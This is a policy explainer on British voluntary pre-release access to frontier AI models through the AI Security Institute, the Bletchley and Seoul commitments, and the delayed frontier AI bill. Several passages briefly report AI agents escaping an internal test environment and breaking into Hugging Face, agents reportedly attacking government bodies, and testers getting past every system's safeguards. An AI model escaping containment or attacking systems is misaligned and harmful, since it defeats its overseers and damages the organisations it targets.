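# Voluntary pre-release access to AI models in the UK and the delayed frontier AI bill

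## What companies promised Britain in 2023 and what the bill was to do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, most of them American. Since 2023 British governments have sought pre-release access to these models, which lets an outside tester examine them before the public or customers can use them. The tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government unit that opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. AISI depends on voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the biggest developers, but by December 2026 no government had introduced a frontier AI bill to Parliament.

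### The June 2023 pledge

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the first promise on 12 June 2023. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models" for research and safety purposes. The access would help build better evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and help the government understand the opportunities and risks.

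Sunak announced only that, and the wording let companies offer either early or priority access. Early access ordinarily means access before other people have it. Priority access could mean much less, such as a place at the front of the queue for a model already on sale. A company that gave officials a generous account on launch day could fairly claim to have given priority access. Sunak did not specify any models, length of time or kind of access. A week later The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

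In the same speech Sunak committed £100 million to an expert taskforce on AI safety and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. But his government's white paper of March 2023 had set out five non-binding principles, proposed no new regulator and left AI to existing regulators, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), a survey from an association of privacy professionals. In February 2024 ministers accepted that they would probably legislate eventually, but only once they were "confident that it is the right thing to do".

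### The Bletchley Park statement

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which produced two separate texts. On the first day, 28 signatories signed the Bletchley Declaration, which concerns the risks of AI in general. On the second day, 2 November, a smaller group agreed to a text on testing. Rappler reported that China's vice minister of science and technology had signed the declaration, but that China was absent the next day and did not join the agreement on testing.

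The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement, which is a host's summary of a meeting and doesn't have the force of a treaty or contract. It lists the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, plus the European Union. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

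The wording is weak, and no company undertakes to hand a model to anyone. In the opening sentence, all these leaders "have recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. Later they announce a shared objective, acknowledge a list of points and express a shared ambition. Governments "plan" to invest in testing and "will plan to collaborate" with one another. The firmest wording about companies is that developers "have responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing", which refers to tests that the developers run themselves.

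The statement neither uses nor defines the word "access". Its only milestone is for the government, which was to have AISI's evaluation process built in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. Testing was to take place "before and after" deployment, but the statement does not specify a number of days or define deployment, so a limited trial with chosen customers might or might not count. It sets no consequence for a company that declines to take part, or for a model that does badly.

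Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that external evaluations happen "for frontier AI models developed within their countries". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral is French, but the other developers on the list are American. Read literally, this leaves the US government to see that outsiders test the models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's claim to a role rests on a later provision, which preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever companies deploy the models. Governments also planned to share test results with countries where companies deploy the models, when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

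### What ministers and newspapers made of it

Sunak described a firmer agreement on the day. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released", leaving out the "after". He also welcomed "the agreement of the companies here today to deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models. The published statement, which people have cited ever since, contains no such agreement, though the companies may have given it at the summit or in private.

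The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, restored the "after" and called the agreement "historic" instead of "landmark". Officials presented the plan as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging the safety of their own models. The release quotes two company heads, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both welcomed the new institute warmly. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving it a model before release. The most sceptical remark came from Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, who thought voluntary commitments were good but not meaningful "without more accountability".

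Journalists mostly repeated the ministers' account. The statement recognised the importance of testing, but the headline of Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described this as a commitment. In the article, Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute and one of three civil society representatives at the summit table, praised the "pre-deployment testing commitments" but warned that a handful of private actors might entrench their dominance. The following spring, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote more modestly that the countries and companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which is about what the statement supports.

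The June pledge covered access to models, but not clearly before release, and the November statement endorsed pre-release testing without promising access. The promise people now remember, that companies would let Britain examine their models before launch, comes from Sunak's description of the two. The companies publicly accepted a principle and did not correct his generous description at the time, which carries some political weight. But AISI and each company still had to negotiate every practical term, and whether a company kept its word will depend heavily on which version of the promise it is held to.

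### What Seoul added

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

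The companies promised less on outside testing. They agreed that, when assessing risks, they should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". These evaluations could come from independent third parties, the companies' home governments or other bodies that those governments think suitable. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models, "if at all". A company could therefore say that no outsider takes part and argue that it had complied.

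The Seoul commitments were voluntary, like everything before them, but they improved on the Bletchley text by stating what the companies themselves would do. A reader could also check whether a framework had appeared on time, though the deadline applied only to publishing a framework and not to handing over a model. The phrase about home governments repeated a problem in the Bletchley text. An American developer's home government is the US government, so AISI is involved only if the US government thinks it suitable or the company chooses to treat it as an independent evaluator.

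### AISI has staff and money but no powers

AISI grew out of Sunak's taskforce, which its launch put "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It was initially part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, states that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The institute would not certify any system as safe or bear responsibility for release decisions. Companies and other bodies would exchange information with it "on a voluntary basis".

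DSIT justified building a body that could not compel anyone by saying that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need knowledge that companies do not and should not have. To find out whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, the tester must know what real help would look like, and on matters of national security much of that knowledge is secret. The department hoped the body's results would help companies and governments make better decisions and give early warning of the worst risks.

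The institute grew quickly. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported having two dozen researchers in February 2024. Later, under its new name, the AI Security Institute listed more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its other leaders include people from Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. DSIT planned a slightly smaller budget of £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The Treasury then announced another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

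None of this rests on an Act of Parliament. Ministers created and renamed AISI by their own decision, and they can shrink or close it the same way. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments, as the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) records. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

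AISI has no statutory power, so companies face no penalty for refusing its requests. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has "no legal power to compel companies to share models" and relies on their goodwill, and that only legislation would change this. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

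In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, compared the present to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 gave those four inspectors the right to enter mills. AISI has far more expertise than they had, but it can test models before release only if the companies agree.

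### What a tester can see, and when

"Access" can mean several quite different things, and a company can truthfully say that it gave access while giving very little.

At the lowest level of access, testers use the ordinary interface, either typing questions as a paying customer would or sending thousands automatically. This shows how the product behaves but is a poor guide to what the model can do, because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that question, but not whether the model could answer it without them.

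A tester can measure what a model is capable of if the company supplies a version without safeguards, either by leaving out the training to refuse or by switching off the filters. This matters because safeguards fail. DSIT conceded in the founding paper that the safeguards of 2023 could not stop a determined person from misusing an AI system. A thorough tester wants the version without safeguards to find out how much harm the model could do, and the version with them to find out how hard it is to get the model to do it.

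Internal documents are a third kind of access. They include the company's own test results, an account of how it trained the model, the design of its safeguards and its release plans. Testers can use them to check the company's reasoning and to examine areas the company did not. Without these documents, testers have to guess where the weak points are and may spend scarce days repeating the company's work.

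The fullest form of access is a copy of the weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up a model. Somebody with a copy can run the model on their own machines, examine its internal workings and train it further to see what that brings out. They could also leak the weights or have them stolen, so companies guard them more closely than almost anything else they own. Companies can also give partial access, for example by letting a tester retrain a model on the company's own computers. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (these are "open-weight" models), and AISI can then get them on release day, at the same time as everybody else.

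The timing of access matters as much as its depth. If testers find a problem before release, the company can repair the model, strengthen a filter or postpone the launch. After release, people who might exploit the problem already have the model. If the weights are open, the developer lacks even a partial remedy because it cannot recall the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes such models as "difficult to control once released".

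The number of days testers get also matters. They can run an automated set of questions quickly, but it takes longer to have specialists probe a model by hand, or to compare how well novices do a dangerous task with and without its help. Hurried testers tend to underestimate a model's capabilities because they haven't had time to find the best way of using it. DSIT listed this "evaluation-capability gap" among the research problems for the new institute. An early version of a model gives testers more time but may change before launch, while the finished version tends to arrive when little time remains.

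Even testing before release may come too late for some risks, because companies run their models internally first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face, according to Elizabeth Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. A right to examine models shortly before launch might not have prevented this.

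### The bill, and how a bill becomes law

The frontier AI bill was to place binding rules on what Labour's manifesto called "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Its main measure would have turned the voluntary promise of testing before release into a legal duty.

Work on a British government bill usually starts well before Parliament sees it. Ministers agree a policy and often publish it for consultation, and then specialist lawyers draft the text. Parliamentary time is limited, so the government has to choose which bills to put forward. It announces its choices in the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of each session of Parliament, about once a year and sometimes less often. A mention in the speech signals intent but creates no law and sets no deadline, and ministers can drop the plan without a vote.

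Once ministers introduce a bill, it goes through the same steps in the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and it can begin in either:

- First reading, a formality at which the House publishes the text.
- Second reading, a debate and possibly a vote on the principle.
- Committee stage, when members go through the bill line by line and can amend it.
- Report stage, when the whole House considers further amendments.
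- Third reading, a last debate and vote.

The two Houses then settle any differences over the wording, and the bill becomes an Act when the King gives royal assent. A bill that has not become law by the end of the session lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over to the next one.

A government with a majority in the Commons can expect to win these votes. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot block them, and by convention they do not vote down a measure that the governing party promised in its manifesto. The main obstacle for a bill like this one therefore comes before first reading, when ministers decide whether to introduce it.

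The time the rest takes varies widely. The Online Safety Act began as a white paper in April 2019, entered Parliament as a bill in March 2022 and became law in October 2023. According to IAPP, its main duties were still not in force in March 2024 because they needed further regulations and codes of practice. By contrast, Parliament passed an emergency law in a single day in April 2025 to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces.

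Any backbench MP or peer can also introduce a private member's bill, as Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, did in November 2023 with a bill to create an AI regulator. Such bills rarely become law and serve mainly to put pressure on ministers. Members can also try to amend a government bill on a related subject, if the amendment falls within that bill's scope. In October 2026, members used this route to add a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential and digital services.

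The Crime and Policing Act 2026 may let ministers make detailed regulations without a new bill. It gives them a power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it as of October 2026, according to Rough.

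## The view that voluntary access took the place of a law

By the end of 2026 Britain had a large testing institute, AISI, and no frontier AI law. Many of the MPs, peers and campaigners who want a law think the institute helps to explain why there isn't one. In their view, ministers could point to AISI and the access companies gave it whenever somebody asked what the government was doing about dangerous models, so they never quite had to legislate. Rough describes the same pattern in a briefing for MPs that takes no side, writing that in the absence of a new framework, the government concentrated on summits and on institutions that can test models.

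### Ten gaps in the British system

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes the fullest case for this view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee is a select committee, a cross-party group that examines government policy and can recommend laws but not make them. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, are Labour MPs, which means much of the criticism comes from within the governing party.

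The committee has no quarrel with AISI. It calls the institute's work "invaluable" and wants ministers to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. Its objection is that Britain has nothing to fall back on if cooperation fails. The committee identifies ten gaps, and voluntary access helps with only a few of them:

| Gap the committee identifies | What voluntary pre-release access can do about it |
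|---|---|
| I. No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Nothing: each company sets its own thresholds |
| II. No statutory power to obtain models | Supplies models for as long as companies agree |
| III. No independent verification of safety claims | Lets AISI check some claims, given enough time and information |
| IV. Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Little, unless testers arrive long before launch |
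| V. No safety evidence required before release | Produces some evidence, though no company has to wait for it |
| VI. No mandatory incident reporting | Nothing |
| VII. No power to restrict or halt a release | Nothing beyond advice |
| VIII. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Gives a warning, if the developer of an open-weight model takes part |
| IX. Weak liability and redress | Nothing |
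| X. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

The lack of a statutory power over access matters even when no company refuses, because a company that is free to refuse can also set the terms. It might, for example, give AISI only three days with a model, leave the filters on, and withhold its internal test results. AISI could complain publicly, but it might then lose access to the next model. If AISI had a legal power, it could ask for the version without safeguards and expect to get it. Verification and pre-release evidence both depend on this kind of access, since AISI can't check a claim about a model it hasn't properly seen.

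Even with better access, AISI would still lack the power to stop a release. Suppose it had every kind of access it wanted and found that a model gave real help to somebody making a pathogen. It could tell the company and ministers, but if the company disagreed, it could launch the model anyway.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, which British regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design (transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan could name only the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decisions. He said most other regimes check after the fact whether a company has complied. The Act's conditions govern how an organisation uses software to make decisions about people, so they would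 not block a general-purpose model for being good at hacking.

The committee wants a government accountable to Parliament, not AISI, to decide which risks society should accept. If Parliament did create a power to stop releases, it would have a practical reason to give that power to a body other than AISI. Company engineers may talk frankly to AISI's researchers as fellow specialists, and would probably say less if the same researchers could fine them. British aviation has a similar division. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. Separation would only partly solve the problem, because a new regulator would need AISI's findings to do its work and companies would know it was receiving them.

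MPs on the committee do not think a power over access would be enough alone. They list five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. They also concede that American and Chinese firms beyond British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. In practice, a British power to stop a release would only keep the product off the British market.

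### Peers, researchers and campaigners

Two months earlier, a committee of MPs and peers had reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy when AI has contributed to a bad decision. The committee argues that the law does not target the people who build AI systems, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, which are often smaller and less able to spot faults.

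In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the notice that accompanied its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights observed that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent a release they consider unacceptably risky. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and a single independent oversight body with powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

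The bill would go far beyond Labour's manifesto. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on some uses, such as software that infers people's emotions. The ban would also cover developing very powerful systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including systems able to escape human control. The committee also reminded ministers that they had said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that they would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models.

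Ministers had two months to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that they made no commitments by the deadline, and that the campaign group and others wrote to the Prime Minister to complain.

Lord Holmes, whose 2023 private member's bill would have created an AI regulator, has continued to argue for AI legislation in the Lords. In a speech on 4 June 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked for a set of principles on a statutory footing, designated AI officers in businesses, and labelling to protect creative work. He said the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient" and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The second criticism matters to any explanation of the delay, because if voters want a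 law, a minister who postpones it ought to lose some public support.

Campaigners who worry about losing control of AI want narrower and tougher rules. ControlAI, a British campaign group, spent 2025 asking MPs and peers to back binding rules on the most powerful systems, and more than 100 had done so by December. In a Commons debate on AI safety that month, the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that inspectors can audit a service that people provide, but have no comparable way to enforce rules when an AI tool provides it (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He wanted Parliament to change what regulation covers and how regulators enforce it.

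These groups agree that goodwill is an inadequate basis for safety, but they don't agree on a bill. Lord Holmes and the human rights committee want a law about AI in general, covering hiring software as well as frontier models. ControlAI is mainly concerned with the few companies developing frontier models. A minister who wanted to delay could say, with some justification, that the groups had not agreed on one proposal for the government to accept or reject.

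### How a promise could displace a law

Together, the complaints form a theory of cause, which starts with the idea that a public pledge from famous companies gives ministers something to show without political risk. Bletchley is the obvious example. Sunak described a firmer agreement than the published statement contained, and even people whose job was to scrutinise the government repeated his description. In May 2024 Wired-Gov carried a statement by Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who then chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the summit had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the institute.

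Clark wanted the next government to name any developer that withheld a model from testing, and to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack powers. Computer Weekly reported that his committee was also worried by accounts that AISI had been unable to access some models. But if MPs believe that companies have already agreed to submit their models, they will naturally demand that the companies keep the agreement. A closer reading of the Bletchley text shows that the companies had agreed to little.

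Testing can then make the danger seem under control, even when the results are worrying. At the February 2026 hearing, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who succeeded Clark as chair, raised with Narayan a finding from AISI's December 2025 report that testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. She asked whether he was confident that Britain could cope. The minister said he would never be complacent and that he worried about it, but that AISI's talent and its ability to work with developers early gave him "some assurance".

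This part of the theory is incomplete because testing also creates alarm, as the same hearing shows. Onwurah could only ask her question because AISI had published the result. A better example came in November 2026, when AISI wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister that summer. AISI warned, with considerable uncertainty, that if development continues as it is, AI may improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. AISI probably would not have sent that letter if it existed only to reassure ministers. Burnham read the letter to MPs, in an exchange that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, and told them that the country needed "a new conversation about AI".

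The last part of the theory is that AISI has its own reason to avoid legal compulsion, which might damage the goodwill it depends on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an operating model centred on keeping pre-launch access to the most advanced models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If officials ask AISI's leaders whether a law would help, they are asking people who need to stay on good terms with the companies.

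This is plausible, but it infers a motive from a position. AISI's staff are civil servants, who do not campaign publicly for or against bills, so their silence is weak evidence of their views. AISI's private advice to ministers would settle the question. AISI also has an incentive to support a law, because a legal right to access models would mean it no longer had to rely on developers' agreement.

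If all three parts of this view are correct, delay makes further delay more likely. Each year of cooperation gives ministers more to lose from a quarrel with the companies, and the argument that Britain would lose its access if it passed a law grows more persuasive as that access becomes more valuable.

### A simple model of pre-emption

Economists call part of this regulatory pre-emption, meaning voluntary action by firms that is just sufficient to make a government decide against a law. The standard account is *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a paper on pollution by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett. In their theory, citizens can organise and lobby for regulation, but this takes time and money. Firms act first, cutting pollution just enough that lobbying over the rest is no longer worthwhile. The three economists also studied releases of toxic chemicals in American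 states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases.

A stripped-down version for the British case puts ministers in the place of the citizens. Let B be the benefit of a law and K its political cost to ministers, which includes parliamentary time, hostile lobbying and the risk of a row with Washington. Let v be the share of the law's benefit that voluntary access already provides, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). A law would add only the part that is missing, so ministers legislate if

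B(1 − v) > K

Companies that want to avoid a law need to raise v until the two sides are equal, which happens at v = 1 − K/B. To use invented numbers, if B is 10 and K is 4, ministers will legislate when there is no voluntary access, because 10 is more than 4. At v = 0.6, a law would add only 4, which does not exceed K, so ministers would not legislate. If K rises to 7, v = 0.3 is enough to prevent a law. If K reaches 10, companies don't need to offer any access.

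So companies should give more access when a law looks more likely. They should also stop near the threshold, because going further takes effort and gives up secrecy without protecting them any more from a law. A frightening incident should raise the threshold. In the autumn of 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described reports of agents from American labs attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. If incidents like these doubled B to 20 while K stayed at 7, companies would have to raise v from 0.3 to 0.65 to prevent a law.

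Pre-emption isn't necessarily bad for the public. If B is 10 and K is 4, access worth 6 leaves everyone as well off as a law worth 10 that carries a burden of 4 to pass, and it avoids the political fight. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off once the costs of influencing policy are counted. In the British case, however, K is the burden on ministers. Some of it may also fall on the country, such as lost trade or investment, but some is only bad headlines and difficulty in the Commons. To the extent that K is only political discomfort, the public gives up 4 points of safety, or 7 in the example where v is 0.3, to spare ministers from it.

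The ten gaps suggest a limit on v. Suppose each gap accounts for one of the 10 points in B, and that perfect voluntary access fully closes three of them: obtaining models, verifying claims and producing evidence before release. Then v cannot exceed 0.3. A law would still add 7 points, so ministers with a K of 4 should legislate anyway. The weights are arbitrary, but if the committee is roughly right about what is missing, access alone could stop a bill only if ministers thought the political downside was large or overestimated what access was worth.

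Ministers may well have overestimated the value of voluntary access, v. They act on their own estimate of v, which a company can raise more easily by holding a signing ceremony than by handing over a copy of its weights. The model assumes that everyone can observe v, but most of the terms between AISI and the companies are private.

It also has only two players, firms and ministers, but in September 2026 a third, the White House, intervened. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Until access returned 17 days later, v was lower, even though no company had chosen to test how little access it could give. Lower access makes a British law more attractive, but a White House prepared to make such a request might also punish Britain for passing one, which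 raises K. We can't tell from the inequality which effect is larger.

This view also doesn't account for companies that want regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on governments in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", and Burnham told MPs that people in the leading labs were worried by the speed of development and had said intervention was needed. A company that wants a global agreement might still dislike a British statute, but it is not giving access simply to avoid a law.

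### Did companies mean to prevent a law, or did ministers find access convenient?

People who say that voluntary access replaced the law may mean that the companies offered access to forestall legislation, or only that ministers found it a convenient reason to wait, whatever the companies intended. The second, weaker claim is much easier to support.

Proving the strong claim would require evidence of intention, such as emails or lobbying papers from 2023 that tied the offer of access to the absence of a bill, or testimony from someone present at the discussions. Without such evidence, the claim would still gain some support if companies became more forthcoming when a bill looked close and less so once ministers had put it off.

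Critics instead have evidence that officials and the industry were close. In February 2024 a Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, which is when officials come to serve the industry they oversee. But SCL, a technology law body, summarised the committee's report as a complaint that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The peers feared that a few firms would dominate the market, and did not say that safety testing had prevented a safety law.

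In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan dated 4 September 2026, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She also called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. It may be one, but Clifford took the job in 2026, so it does not help explain why Anthropic and its rivals made a promise in 2023.

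The timing also counts against the strong claim. When the companies made their first pledge, in June 2023, the government had just published a white paper that proposed no new regulator, so there was no bill to stop. A company might have acted early to prevent one, but it also had simpler reasons to agree that had nothing to do with legislation. AISI offers developers free testing by specialists, some of whom have weapons knowledge that a company can't lawfully hold, and appearing beside the Prime Minister at a summit is good publicity.

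The best evidence for the weak claim is Narayan's testimony to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Chakrabarti said to him that Britain has no system of prior approval for AI like the one it has for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet, but that the government had built AISI to assess models before release. He called this, together with enforcement afterwards, "an appropriate starting position". Onwurah then asked whether he planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said that AISI was "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment" and that he had seen no reason to think changing its design would improve matters. He promised to keep the question under review.

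In both answers, a minister responded to a question about legal powers by describing voluntary access, which closely matches the weak claim. This is not a full admission, because Onwurah had asked about AISI's legal status, not the frontier AI bill, and because a justification offered in 2026 may not be what motivated ministers in 2024 or 2025.

Narayan's reasons also changed. At the Labour conference that autumn, Breese reported, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He now argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought he was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued, but the law doesn't ban developing the model. The argument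 also doesn't address models that companies build in California and sell in Britain. It doesn't depend on access, though, and Narayan changed his reasons so easily that he may never have relied heavily on the earlier one.

By then the government's position was unclear. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quoted Byrne as saying that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". On 30 November Burnham set out four principles, including independent verification by experts who might work inside the labs. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's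 G20 presidency, not as the outline of a bill.

Ministers did use access as a reason not to legislate, at least in early 2026. The claim that access took the place of a law goes further, because it implies that they would have legislated without it. The 17 days without new models in the autumn are the closest thing to a test of that claim. No frontier AI bill followed, which is weak evidence against it, but 17 days is far too short to draft a law, and ministers may have expected the models to return. A better test would be whether AISI's access was given as a reason in the advice ministers received each time they postponed the bill, or only in the speeches afterwards.

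## The view that voluntary access works better than a law

British ministers have defended voluntary access as convenient, but they also argue that Britain learns more about dangerous models when companies open them willingly than it would if the law required them to. Their reasons have changed since 2023, when Rishi Sunak thought it was too early for a law. By December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, Business Secretary in Andy Burnham's government, thought a law might leave Britain without the models.

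### Sunak wanted to test first and legislate later

Sunak gave the original version of this argument in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. He began with a worry he shared with people who want regulation, that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were the ones building it, and that they had an incentive to build quickly. He said Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

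Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He wanted a presumption in favour of innovation, and he asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". In the same speech, he announced the AI Safety Institute to improve that understanding. He said Britain was the natural home for such an institute because the companies had already trusted it, and no other country, with "privileged access" to their models.

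Businesses gave Rishi Sunak qualified support. The employers' group CBI (2023) welcomed his promise not to rush to regulate but also asked for "immediate effective governance". ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that firms across the sector had been asking for clarity and oversight, which a policy of waiting did not give them.

### Five conditions for a law

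In February 2024 the government made Sunak's instinct official policy in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to a consultation on the previous year's white paper. Ministers called the voluntary approach right "today", but wrote that the challenges of AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country". They also admitted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary measures would be harder to run if more firms began building powerful systems.

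They disagreed with their critics about timing. The UK government would consider binding rules for frontier developers only if it concluded that:

- existing measures were no longer adequate;
- it had found interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
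- it could impose the rules without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

This is a sensible list, but all five conditions have to hold at once. If ministers thought each was 80 per cent likely, and the five were unrelated, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three. The true odds would be better than that, since evidence that existing measures have failed will often also show that companies are not cooperating. The bigger weakness is that ministers alone decide whether the conditions have been met, and they set no date for reviewing them.

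The third condition also depends on what the companies had promised, which the government described in two ways in the same document. In the summary, it wrote that developers had "committed to sharing the most powerful AI models with governments for testing". In the chapter on voluntary measures, it wrote that they had pledged "priority access". The summary's description gave ministers more reason to be confident.

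### What the companies signed in 2025

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising a law, and in the following year signed memoranda of understanding with three of the leading developers. These record how the parties intend to cooperate, and all three state that they are voluntary and not legally binding.

The first was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Dario Amodei and Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, signed on 13 February. On testing, it commits Anthropic and AISI only to "continue their research collaboration" on what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose. Most of the text is about other things, including better online public services, the supply chain for advanced AI, help for start-ups and data on how people use Anthropic's models at work. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant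 for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers.

The OpenAI agreement, published on 21 July, is vaguer about testing but covers more subjects. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), joint work on risk "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The two sides also planned to look for uses of AI in justice, defence and education, and to explore a role for OpenAI in the government's AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. OpenAI (2025) described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". The government was already an OpenAI customer and used its technology to run parts of Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant.

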